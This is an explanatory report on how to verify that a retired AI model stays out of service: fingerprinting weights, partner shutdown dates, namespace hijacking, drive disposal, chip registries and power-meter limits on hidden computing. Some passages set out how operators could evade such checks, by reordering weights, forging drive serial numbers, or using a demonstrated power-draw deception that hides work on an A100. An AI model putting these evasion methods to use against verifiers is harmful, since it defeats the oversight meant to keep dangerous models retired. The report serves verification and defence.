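A fingerprint depends on the bytes in a file, and the same weights can be stored as many different sequences of bytes. For example, two common formats each store a number in two bytes, but in hexadecimal notation 0.1 is 2E66 in one and 3DCD in the other. Converting the example model from one format to the other barely affects its answers but changes nearly every byte, so the new file's fingerprint is unrelated to the old one. Adding a line of descriptive text, reordering the layers or splitting one file into twenty also changes the fingerprint, even though every weight keeps its exact value.

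According to Hugging Face, one file in the archive of Stable Diffusion v1.5 has the same hash as Runway's original, and another contains the model converted to a two-byte format with a new header. A search for the original hash would find the first file and miss the second. Runway's release also had two sets of weights, a smaller one for generating images and a larger one for further training, so a register would have needed at least two entries for this model.

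Computing a separate fingerprint for each layer, after removing headers and putting the numbers into one standard format, catches files that someone has renamed, split or rearranged. It does not reliably catch compressed files, because compression rounds the weights and converting them back cannot restore the lost digits.

The verifier can find compressed copies by comparing weights approximately. Suppose it keeps a secret record of 10,000 weights from random positions in the example model and reads the same positions in a suspicious file. For an unrelated model, the correlation between the two lists should be within a few hundredths of zero, because chance correlations in a sample of this size are typically around 1/√10,000, or 0.01. A compressed copy should score close to 1. This method requires access to the suspicious weights, and someone could defeat it by reordering the units inside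 each layer along with their connections. Reordering does not affect tests of the model's answers, because it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

### Which derivatives count as the same model

A verifier also has to know which files the retirement commitment covers. Developers often build new models from old ones, and a new model may be closely or distantly related to the original.

| Derivative | How someone makes it | Would comparing weights reveal the link? |
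|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Stores each weight less precisely | Almost always |
| Fine-tuned | Trains the model further on new data | Usually, because most weights change little |
| Merged | Combines the weights of two or more models | Often, but less clearly as the original's share shrinks |
| Distilled | Trains a separate model to imitate the original's answers | No, because the new model has its own weights |

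A narrow definition covers the original weights and versions that differ only in format or precision. An operator can know whether it has complied with an order that uses this definition. The definition also lets customers keep versions they spent months fine-tuning for harmless purposes, such as sorting invoices. If a regulator gives a company ten days to comply, a narrow order may be the only kind the company can carry out.

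The case for a wider definition is that the reason for retiring a model usually applies to its derivatives too. If a model can help someone make a weapon, a little extra training on poetry probably won't remove that ability. Under the narrow definition, an operator could train the model for one more step, call the result a new model and keep using it. Distillation raises a similar concern, and RAND's study counts mimicry of a model alongside theft and copying.

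A wide definition is hard to limit. Since October 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud business AWS have been able to use a model they have already fine-tuned or distilled as the base for another round, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. Repeated rounds can soon produce a chain of ten models. Text written by popular models also ends up on the web, where other companies collect it as training data, so a rule against training on a retired model's answers might cover almost every later model to some degree.

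An order to delete a model may also need to cover the models it was trained from. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, versions 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion all continued from version 1.2, which continued from version 1.1. A further version, which fills in missing parts of pictures, is version 1.5 trained for another 440,000 steps. An order to delete version 1.5 "and everything derived from it" would cover the picture-filling model but leave versions 1.3 and 1.4, which also continued from version 1.2 and learned from images in the same collection. If the objection is to the images, the order has to cover version 1.1 and everything derived from it.

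The reason for retirement should determine its scope. An operator that retires a model to save money need only say which services will end. When the objection is to the training data, the order should cover every model whose weights descend from training on that data, as the FTC's order against Everalbum did. When the concern is a dangerous ability, ancestry is a good guide to which models to test, but the test results should decide which ones to retire. A distilled model with the ability is as dangerous as the original, unlike a fine-tuned model that has reliably lost it. In all these cases, the verifier needs the register to record each model's parents, because people may not remember them.

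### One model with many shutdown dates

A model that its developer has retired may still be on sale elsewhere. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates, and partners that run the models themselves set their own schedules. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its platforms on 30 November 2026. AWS also sells access to the model through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* schedules the model's retirement there for 8 April 2027 in 31 regions, more than four months after Anthropic's date.

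| Model | Anthropic's own platforms | Amazon Bedrock | Other partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | 10 September to 27 November 2026, depending on region | Google Cloud: 23 August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 June 2026 | – | Snowflake: 1 May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 | – |

The other dates come from Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* and Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. Snowflake, which sells data-analysis software, planned to drop Claude Opus 4 six weeks before Anthropic did, so a partner's withdrawal doesn't show that the developer has retired the model either. Google Cloud offers one version of Anthropic's models that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, and their dates can differ.

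When a verifier tests a partner's service by sending requests, a failed request is only weak evidence that other customers have lost access to the model. Once a model enters its legacy period on AWS, new customers cannot use it, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without activity. If a verifier had opened a new account in October 2026 to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, its requests would have failed, while established customers could have kept using the model for another six months. After the final date, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider.

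Customised versions of a model can also stay in use after new sales end. AWS stops customers from fine-tuning a legacy model, but customers who fine-tuned it earlier can keep running their versions and set up new deployments of them. A useful declaration of withdrawal would give the withdrawal date for every platform and region, and disclose private arrangements and surviving customised versions. The verifier should then test access with an account that was using the model before its retirement.

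AWS also ended service for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2026. Meta had published the weights, so this ended one way to rent the model but did not affect the copies people had downloaded.

### Coming back on purpose or by accident

One good reason to bring back a retired model is to rerun experiments that used it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined research papers that used closed models from the major providers. By June 2026, 14,723 of them (71.6%) relied on at least one model that its provider had deprecated, meaning marked for retirement or already shut down. For 1,348 papers, every such model had been shut down, so nobody could rerun those experiments through an official service. Operators of archives should therefore expect legitimate requests to reopen them. A planned return is easy to reconcile with verification if the operator announces the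 dates, purpose and machines beforehand.

Accidental returns are harder to anticipate because they often come from software that is working correctly. Large computer systems commonly have a controller that compares the running programs with a saved description of what should be running, and restarts anything missing. If an engineer stops the example model by hand but leaves it in the saved description, the controller may start it again within minutes. After a serious failure, staff may also rebuild a system from a backup made before the retirement, bringing back the weights, the settings that started the model and the permissions of everyone who used it.

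The operator should therefore remove the model from the saved description before stopping it, and keep a list of retirements to apply after every restoration. Servers can also compute each model file's fingerprint before loading it and refuse any file whose fingerprint is on the list. This would stop most honest mistakes, since a restored file is normally identical to the original, but it would not stop someone who deliberately converted the file.

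A retired model can also return through an old endpoint, a network address to which customers' software sends requests. The operator decides which model answers there, and engineers sometimes configure an older model as a reserve for when the newer one is overloaded. If they forget this setting, the retired model may go unused for months and then answer a few thousand requests on a busy afternoon. A verifier that sends test requests on a quiet day would miss this, so it should also ask for the routing settings and the records of which model answered each request. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and access key. A similar record covering all customers and internal users would be good evidence of withdrawal, provided the operator could not edit it.

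Access keys and passwords often still work after the service they were created for has closed. RAND cites a 2023 scan by Tom Forbes that found 57 working AWS keys in packages on PyPI, a public library of Python software. If a forgotten key can still read the archive, whoever finds it may be able to copy the model without breaking into anything. Operators should cancel the retired service's credentials on the day it closes, then test that they no longer work. More generally, RAND recommends removing unnecessary permissions frequently.

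### Names that someone else can claim

A retired model's name sometimes starts working again but leads to a different model. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's username and the model name, and many programs download models using only that combination. When an author deletes their account, a stranger can register the username and upload a different model under the same full name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) investigated this problem for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and described it in *Model Namespace Reuse*.

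Researchers found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, both of which let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. To test the risk, they registered one name from each catalogue and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computers. Both platforms ran the code, giving the researchers access to the machine or container that hosted the model. The researchers then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

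The fault is harder to notice when the original author has transferred the model to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so customers' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the old account disappears and a stranger claims its name, the redirect stops and the programs load the stranger's model instead, without interruption in service.

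Since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily and blocked models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. The researchers advise developers to specify the exact version of a model and to search their code for names that others could claim. For sensitive systems, they also recommend keeping a checked copy in storage the developer controls. This is sensible for security but conflicts with retirement, because the publisher cannot erase private copies. Publishers can reduce the need for such copies by keeping their old account open, with a notice in place of the model, so that nobody else can take the name.

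An answer from a retired model's address does not prove that the model has returned to service. A verifier would have to identify the model that answered, by its file if possible and otherwise by its behaviour.

Storage locations can have the same weakness. In June 2026 Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* reported a fault in the software customers use to upload models to Vertex AI. The software checked whether a storage location with the expected name existed, but not whether it belonged to the customer, according to VPNCentral's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison*, so someone else could have claimed the name first and replaced the customer's model. Google fixed the fault, and customers need version 1.148.0 or later. If an operator closes an old storage location and its name becomes available to others, a forgotten backup program could keep sending files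 to whoever claims the name. The operator should keep the empty location under its own account until the logs show that no program still uses it, and have every program check who owns a location before sending weights there.

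## Hardware that is reused, resold or scrapped

An operator that has erased a model's files and closed its old addresses still has the machines, which it can reuse, sell, store or send to a recycler. The drives may still hold the model, and smaller components may hold passwords or keys. The accelerators hold no data once they lose power, but they can run another copy of the model.

### What each part of a server retains

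Flash memory keeps its data without power because each cell traps electrons on an electrically insulated gate (Schneider, Lautner and colleagues, *In Search of Lost Data*, 2025). Accelerator memory needs power because it stores bits as small charges that leak away unless the hardware refreshes them many times a second. The lifetimes below are approximate.

| Part | What may be on it | How long it lasts without power |
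|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | Weights, checkpoints, logs | Years, often decades |
| Solid-state drives | The same | Months to years, less if worn or hot |
| Accelerator and main memory | Weights in use, decrypted keys, customers' text | Seconds, or longer if somebody chills it |
| Network cards | Settings and credentials; on advanced cards, an operating system and files | Years, in flash |
| Management controller | Administrators' passwords, certificates, logs | Years, in flash |
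| Accelerator chips | Built-in identity keys, but no weights | Permanently |

The management controller is a small computer that lets administrators monitor and restart a server remotely. It keeps running when the server is shut down but still plugged in, so staff should unplug retired machines.

Small components often use eMMC, a flash chip with a built-in controller. Schneider and colleagues describe how much the eMMC standard's several commands for removing data differ. After an "erase", the addresses read as blank, but the controller may postpone the physical erasure. After a "discard", some or all of the original data may still be readable. Only "sanitize" forces the chip to remove everything from the areas that the computer can no longer address. A factory reset could use any of these commands, so the operator should ask the manufacturer which one it uses.

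Companies often forget to wipe network equipment. The security firm ESET bought 18 second-hand business routers and found complete configuration data on nine, while previous owners had properly wiped only five, according to SecurityWeek. ESET reported that the leftover data included corporate credentials and cryptographic keys. A key left on a router could unlock an encrypted model stored elsewhere. Disposal lists should therefore include every device with flash memory, and somebody should check that staff have wiped each one.

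### Leftover data in working memory

Accelerator memory is safe soon after someone unplugs the machine, but it can leak data while the machine stays on. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, reported that some graphics processors did not clear their local memory between programs. Local memory is a small, fast area for numbers the chip is currently using.

The company tested for the flaw with two short programs. One filled local memory with a known value, and the other read local memory without writing to it first. If the second program found the value, one user could read what another had left behind. The company tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on devices from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google confirmed it on some Imagination processors. Nvidia said its current devices were unaffected, though researchers had previously found similar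 leaks on its chips.

On one AMD graphics card, an attacker could collect about 181 megabytes during a single query to a model with 7 billion parameters, enough for the researchers to reconstruct the model's answer. They could also capture about 80 megabytes of weights. That is far too little to copy the model, but they judged it enough to recognise a published one.

The affected GPUs did not clear memory before the next program started. AMD began releasing fixes in May 2024, and by mid-2025 AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* listed updates for several data-centre accelerators, including the MI300X. The fix is a new operating mode that stops programs from running side by side and clears the chip's registers between them. AMD leaves it off by default because it slows shared machines, so an administrator has to turn it on. An operator that passes a server from one customer to another should check this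 setting or cut the power in between.

### What buyers find on used drives

University of Hertfordshire researchers found previous owners' data on 59% of 200 used hard drives from the United States and Britain, according to Comparitech, which commissioned the study. Garfinkel and Shelat found recoverable data on the same share of drives they acquired in 2003 (49 of 83). In early 2019, the data-recovery firm Ontrack found data on 66 of 159 drives, or 42%, Recycling Today reported.

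Many sellers seem to try to remove their data and fail. Abertay University's *Researchers recover 75,000 'deleted' files from pre-owned USB drives* (2020) describes 100 USB drives from an online auction site. Ninety-eight looked empty, but previous owners had properly wiped only 32. Trying to recover the data before selling the drives would have exposed the problem.

These figures probably overstate the risk from a well-run data centre, since many of the sellers were private individuals. In a Swiss survey, *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Korka and colleagues, 2024), many buyers never inspected what was on a used device, and none used forensic tools. This is much less reassuring for an AI company than for someone selling a family computer, because anybody who knows that a drive came from one has a good reason to examine it.

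Sending equipment to a recycler does not guarantee its destruction either. Schneider and colleagues bought 614 cheap USB drives that sellers advertised as new, and recovered earlier users' data from 75 of them. Recyclers had probably removed memory chips from old phones and other appliances and sold them to manufacturers. A working chip is worth more than its raw materials, so recyclers prefer to sell it whole. Neither price nor appearance reliably predicted which drives held old data. These owners needed to sanitize or destroy the memory before they gave up their devices.

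### How Morgan Stanley lost track of its drives

The best-documented failure at a large company began in 2016, when the American bank Morgan Stanley closed two data centres. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022). The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience destroying data. A specialist subcontractor was supposed to wipe the devices, record each one in a database the bank could read, and resell what still had value. Early in the project, the moving company stopped using the specialist without telling the bank and began selling equipment to another firm, which believed the drives were already blank. The moving company continued to bill Morgan Stanley for wiping them.

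The moving company sold about 4,900 devices. Many held no data, but 53 were storage arrays containing about 1,000 hard drives. The buyer issued "certificates of indemnification", in which it stated only that it had taken possession of the equipment and accepted the risk of loss. The moving company forwarded these to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction, and nobody at the bank read them.

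The bank found out in October 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say that he had bought some of the drives at an online auction and could read the bank's data. In 2021 the bank obtained 14 more drives from another buyer, and 13 of them held a total of at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order.

The firm that bought the drives also received 8,000 backup tapes. About a year and a half later, it told Morgan Stanley by email that it had sent them for incineration, and the bank has no other evidence that they were destroyed. The bank also checked its records of old branch-office devices against those it could find, and 42 were missing. Those devices could encrypt their data, but the bank did not turn encryption on until 2018. Even then, a fault limited it to new data, so destroying the keys would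 have left the older files readable.

| What went wrong | What would probably have caught it |
|---|---|
| The moving company replaced its subcontractor | Approving every firm by name and contacting each one directly |
| Entries in the wiping database stopped | Comparing the database with shipments every week |
| The certificates did not mention destruction | Reading them and matching serial numbers |
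| The bank's 60–70% share of resale money never arrived | Asking for it, with a list of the devices sold |
| Storage arrays left with their drives still inside | Following the bank's own rule on separate or secure transport |
| 42 branch devices disappeared | Counting devices regularly while they were in use |

Morgan Stanley could have detected almost every warning sign at the time without advanced technology. The US bank regulator OCC (2020) fined two of its banks $60 million, citing poor oversight of contractors and the lack of a proper inventory of the data on the devices. The SEC added $35 million. Morgan Stanley also agreed to a $68.2 million settlement with customers, which required it to hire an outside firm to look for the lost devices, according to Resource Recycling (2022). These sums total over $163 million, excluding another $6.5 million reported in the Florida Attorney General's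 *Attorney General Moody Recovers $6.5 Million from Morgan Stanley*.

A storage array spreads each file across several drives, so a buyer needs most of them, in the right order, to rebuild a file. A single drive can still expose thousands of customer records, but it would hold only scattered pieces of an AI model. A buyer who receives the whole array gets the whole model, as does anyone who buys a server whose local drive held a complete copy.

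### Chain of custody

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held each item, from its removal to its destruction or reuse. For an AI server, it could work like this:

1. Before shutdown, staff list every drive, accelerator and network card by serial number, and record which drives held the model.
2. They sanitize the drives while these are still in the building, so that a later theft exposes nothing readable.
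3. They pack the drives in containers with numbered seals that show signs of opening. Two people sign for each container.
4. At every handover, the recipient checks the seals and the count before accepting the delivery.
5. At the destruction site, a witness whom the verifier has chosen opens the containers and scans each drive as it enters the machine.
6. The verifier checks that the number of drives on the original list equals the number destroyed, stored, reused and sold. Any difference remains an open case until somebody explains it.

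Sampling works much less well here than it does for the sectors of one drive. Suppose that the example model ran on 200 servers with eight drives each, and that someone has replaced one of the 1,600 drives with a blank. If the witness checks 80 drives at random, the chance of picking the replacement is only

80 ÷ 1,600 = 5%.

A single drive can hold the whole model, so the witness should check every drive. At ten seconds per scan, this takes less than five hours.

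Serial numbers can also fail to match for innocent reasons. When Morgan Stanley had 61 other servers destroyed in 2017, the moving company's certificate did not list the 244 drives inside. A corrected certificate listed them, but its serial numbers did not match the bank's. Each drive had several serial numbers, and the two companies had written down different ones. With the drives already destroyed, the bank had to get information from the manufacturers to explain the mismatch. The parties should agree beforehand on which number to use, and compare their lists before destroying anything.

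A dishonest operator can forge a drive's serial number. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate's fraudulent HDD scandal expands* describes sellers who passed off used Seagate data-centre drives as new by erasing usage records, altering serial numbers and changing labels. Jeffrey reports in *Seagate HDD fraud also includes IronWolf Pro lineup, more details uncovered* that some had already run for 15,000 to 50,000 hours, or roughly two to six years. An operator could similarly put the serial number of a drive that holds a model on a blank drive, then shred the blank one. Buyers found ways to detect the altered Seagate drives, but a verifier that distrusts the operator should not rely on that. It should attach its own marks or seals while the model is still in service, and check them again at the shredder.

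A contractor's certificate deserves some weight if it lists every drive, gives the date and method, and comes directly from a firm that the operator does not control. A certificate that covers a "load" of equipment, or that reaches the verifier through the company under inspection, is very weak evidence. An internal auditor can often accept a good certificate along with a few surprise visits, but for a dangerous model, the verifier should send its own witness.

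### Accounting for retired chips

Accelerators need a chain of custody because they can be reused. A chip registry would record each accelerator's serial number, owner, location and status, such as in use, stored, sold or destroyed. Inspectors would need a reliable starting point, and Scher and Thiergart suggest counting the chips in declared data centres or monitoring the factories that make them, then using cameras to check that none leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and training can be spread over many sites.

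Each status requires different evidence. To confirm destruction, a witness has to watch it and match the serial numbers. Stored chips need seals and repeat visits, or a power meter that would detect them being switched on. For chips the operator has sold, the registry is useful only if the buyer has to register too. Reassigned chips are the hardest to account for, because inspectors can confirm where they are but learn little about what they are computing.

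A registry also has to be extremely accurate to rule out that one retired model is still running. If it covers 100,000 accelerators and is 99.9% accurate, 100 chips are unaccounted for, which could run six copies of the example model at sixteen chips each. Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a registry suits that purpose much better. It can support a limit on a country's total computing power even if it misses a few servers.

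Some chips could report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a private key. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance ≈ 100 kilometres × reply time in milliseconds.

A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within about 500 kilometres of the server. Slow equipment can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further. The main weakness, as Scher and Thiergart point out, is that anyone who extracts the chip's private key can install it in another device, which then answers from the approved location while the real chip works elsewhere.

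Location checks can show that a reassigned chip is still in the right region, but only if the chip responds. A retired chip that doesn't respond could be in a locked storeroom, shredded, or smuggled to a new owner who keeps it offline. The check can't distinguish between these cases, so somebody has to go and look for the chip.

### Location rules and products in late 2026

US lawmakers want location checks mainly to stop companies from smuggling AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported chips have not gone to prohibited destinations. The options include inspections, statements from companies and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

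The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could move evidence before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism seems right. An owner who knew the date could also borrow chips to make up the count.

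Congress may soon act on chip exports. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since it was among three such bills under consideration in November.

Acting on its own, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the location and identity of chips and already monitors more than 100,000 of them, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. It is creating three senior compliance and security posts that report to the chief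 executive, according to Morales (2026), *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

These measures would help a verifier of retired hardware only a little. The bill covers exported chips and Nvidia's requirement covers foreign neoclouds, so neither applies to a server that an American company retires in the United States. A chip's location also does not show who is using it over the internet. New US rules from November 2026 deal with remote access separately, by requiring licences for advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

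### Destruction or reuse

An operator can destroy a server's drives and keep its accelerators, which removes most of the risk that the machine still holds the model and gives up little of its value. At the $90 that Baker and colleagues cite for a two-terabyte drive, replacing 30 terabytes of storage costs about $1,350. Data-centre drives cost more, but the server's eight accelerators are worth many times as much.

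| Option | Cost | Waste | What a verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitize everything and reassign it | Staff time | Very little | The listed drives hold no usable weights, if the method worked |
| Sanitize everything and sell it | Staff time, minus the sale price | Very little | The same, but the chips are hard to trace afterwards |
| Destroy the drives and reuse the rest | New drives and a witness | Moderate | The listed drives are gone; the chips can still run any model |
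| Destroy everything | The full value of the server | High | The listed drives and chips are gone |

Reuse is cheaper and creates less electronic waste, and it can be done carefully. Seagate refurbishes and tests used drives and resells them with a distinctive label, according to TechPowerUp, so buyers know what they are getting. Sellers of old servers could similarly publish, or at least give a regulator, the serial numbers of the accelerators they sell and the names of the buyers.

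Sanitizing and reassigning the hardware is enough for most retirements. It suits an operator that is replacing a model to save money, encrypted its drives from the start, and keeps the machines under its own control. An auditor can check the erasure logs, read back some of the drives, and confirm that the serial numbers match. A customer whose private data went into the model could reasonably accept the same evidence from an independent auditor.

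If the model is dangerous, or the verifier suspects that the operator has altered the drives' firmware, the operator should destroy the drives and any other part with enough flash to hold a useful piece of the model. It should also destroy smaller parts that may hold keys, unless it can show that the keys no longer unlock anything. The operator can then cut the power to the accelerators and reuse them. Destroying accelerators makes sense mainly when an agreement limits how much computing power a company or country may have. In that case, the verifier should count the chips before they are shredded and count any new ones that arrive.

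## How much hidden computing a power meter can rule out

An operator that keeps its old accelerators may promise that they are unused. Computing takes electricity, so a verifier can check this with a power meter. The check is simple if the operator has disconnected the machines, and much harder if it has left them on but idle.

### Disconnected machines

A disconnected machine should draw no power. If the meter on its supply cable shows more than the meter's reading error, the verifier knows something is wrong and can send somebody to look. The verifier doesn't need to know anything about the chips or the models that might run on them.

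*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires owners to power off AI hardware when current methods cannot give enough assurance that it is not being used for prohibited work. Inspectors on site, or another approved method, must then regularly confirm that it remains off.

An operator could fake a reading of zero by powering the machine from another source or moving it to another building. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest looking for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the meter's reading with the heat the site gives off. The cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose for tracking chips would also show if anyone moved the machine. With these precautions, a zero reading is very strong evidence that the machine did no computing while the meter was running. Even a rival state could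 accept the reading if its own inspectors had installed the meter.

### Why idle machines are harder

Operators often have good reasons to leave machines on, such as keeping them ready as spares. But an idle accelerator draws a fair amount of power, and the amount depends on its software and what it was doing a moment before.

For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. An Nvidia L40S drew about 35 watts with no program loaded and about 110 watts with a program loaded but doing almost nothing. In a separate test, power was still high after 34 minutes of inactivity. All six types of GPU in the study, including Nvidia's recent B200, drew more power with an inactive program loaded than with none.

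The verifier therefore has to decide which readings count as idle. If it accepts 110 watts because a card might have an unused program loaded, it also has to accept 110 watts from a card that is secretly doing a little work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the range of idle power on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre accelerator from 2020. They tested five idle states: before any program had started, with a program running but inactive, with data also in memory, straight after heavy work, and after a minute's rest. The 25 readings ranged from 62.9 watts, before any program had started, to 96.2 watts, straight after heavy work. Power then fell to 76.5 watts over the next four readings. Allowing for a 5% measurement error at each end widens the range to 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a band of 41.2 watts.

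### Why one reading fits many amounts of work

Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power with a simple model:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

An operation is a single multiplication or addition. Overhead is the power the chip draws even when it isn't computing, such as power lost to current leaking through its transistors. Energy per operation is usually around a picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule. At 1 pJ per operation, a trillion operations per second add one watt.

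The meter shows only the total. If a chip draws 100 watts above its overhead, it might be doing 100 trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each or 50 trillion at 2 pJ each. The operator can change the energy per operation in several ways:

| What the operator changes | How much it changes the energy per operation on an A100 |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit integers to 32-bit decimals | 13.5 times |
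| The values of the numbers | 1.88 times |
| Where the chip keeps the numbers | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 times (an estimate, not a measurement) |

Number format has the largest effect on energy per operation because longer numbers need more circuitry for each multiplication. The values being multiplied also matter because a transistor uses energy mainly when it switches. Multiplying zeros causes very little switching, so it uses much less energy than multiplying values that flip every bit at each step. Energy per operation also rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 10% below normal voltage to 10% above multiplies the energy by (1.1 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 1.5.

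Other researchers have found similar effects. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found that changing only the values in a matrix multiplication varied an A100's power by up to 67%. A later study, cited in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), found changes of nearly 40% and repeated some of its tests on other cards, including the newer H100.

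Operators can also reduce the energy per operation with ordinary settings. In *Green500*, Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026) ran a standard benchmark on 320 H100s. Lowering each chip's power limit from 700 to 450 watts slowed the benchmark by 11% but reduced its energy use by about 20%.

In the tests by Kimpson and colleagues, energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation, depending on the combination of settings. One kilojoule of electricity could therefore power between about 51 trillion and 1,270 trillion operations.

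### The largest amount of work that could be hidden

A power record can set an upper limit on how much computing took place, though it cannot show the actual amount. Kimpson and colleagues call this limit β (beta). It is the largest amount of hidden work that the record cannot exclude, as a fraction of what the chip could do in the same period.

Suppose that the operator has declared some work, and that the verifier has confirmed by other means that it ran. An honest operator might have used expensive data values and had a high overhead, so the verifier must accept a fairly high energy total. A dishonest operator can do the same declared work with cheap values and a low overhead, then spend the difference on hidden work:

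spare energy = declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) + overhead band × time

Dividing the spare energy by the energy cost of one hidden operation gives the largest number of hidden operations. Dividing again by the chip's capacity turns this into a fraction:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + overhead band ÷ (r_hidden × F)

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, each r is an energy per operation, and F is the chip's rated speed.

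Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

γ (gamma) is how much faster the chip runs the hidden work's number format than the declared one. β is the smaller of the two limits.

For declared work in a 16-bit format, the A100's rated speed is 312 trillion operations per second, and Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. They assumed the hidden work would use 8-bit integers, which the chip is rated to process twice as fast, so γ is 2. To measure the energy hidden work uses, they kept a burst of declared work fixed within a ten-second window and added more and more 8-bit multiplications of zeros. Each extra operation used about 0.53 pJ, and they took the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, 0.51 pJ. This is less than the 0.786 pJ above because it leaves out power the chip would have drawn anyway.

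With these figures, the energy limit is about 2.14h + 0.26 and the capacity limit is 2 − 2h:

| Declared work, as a share of capacity | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

As declared work increases, the operator can conceal more energy use but has less time to run hidden computations. The worst case for the verifier is declared work of 42%, where β reaches 1.16. β can exceed 1 because it counts hidden 8-bit operations against the chip's slower 16-bit capacity. A verifier with only the power record and the confirmed declaration therefore cannot rule out a hidden workload with more operations than the chip could have done openly at 16-bit precision.

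β may overstate what an operator can really achieve, because it assumes the cheapest declared work, the lowest overhead and the cheapest hidden work all at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also built a working deception on another A100. An honest run did some declared work with expensive values and then sat idle. A cheating run did the same number of declared operations with cheap values and filled the spare time with hidden 8-bit work, while staying below the energy total that would raise an alarm. It hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this card is therefore somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is far too much for a verifier who wants to know whether a small retired model is running.

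### How other evidence lowers the limit

The limit is much lower if the verifier can learn or safely assume more about the work. Each row below includes the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The verifier knows that the declared work ran, and in which number format | 1.16 |
| It reruns that work on its own hardware to measure the energy it should use | 0.34 |
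| The hidden work consists of language-model layers like those in the tests | 0.071 |
| The chip is warm and has a program loaded throughout | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work removes most of the uncertainty about how much energy it uses, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed and voltage that the operator used. Kimpson and colleagues write that no deployable method yet exists for checking these, and without one β stays at about 1. They also assume that the two sets of hardware differ by only 0.05 pJ per operation. When they repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%. A difference of 0.2 pJ, which might arise between chips from different makers, would raise β from 0.34 to about 0.54.

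The condition about language-model layers has a large effect because the 0.51 pJ figure comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful computing. Kimpson and colleagues also ran a layer from Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, on real text. It used at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times as much. That is a reasonable estimate of the energy a retired language model would use per operation, but a skilled operator might find a way to run it with less.

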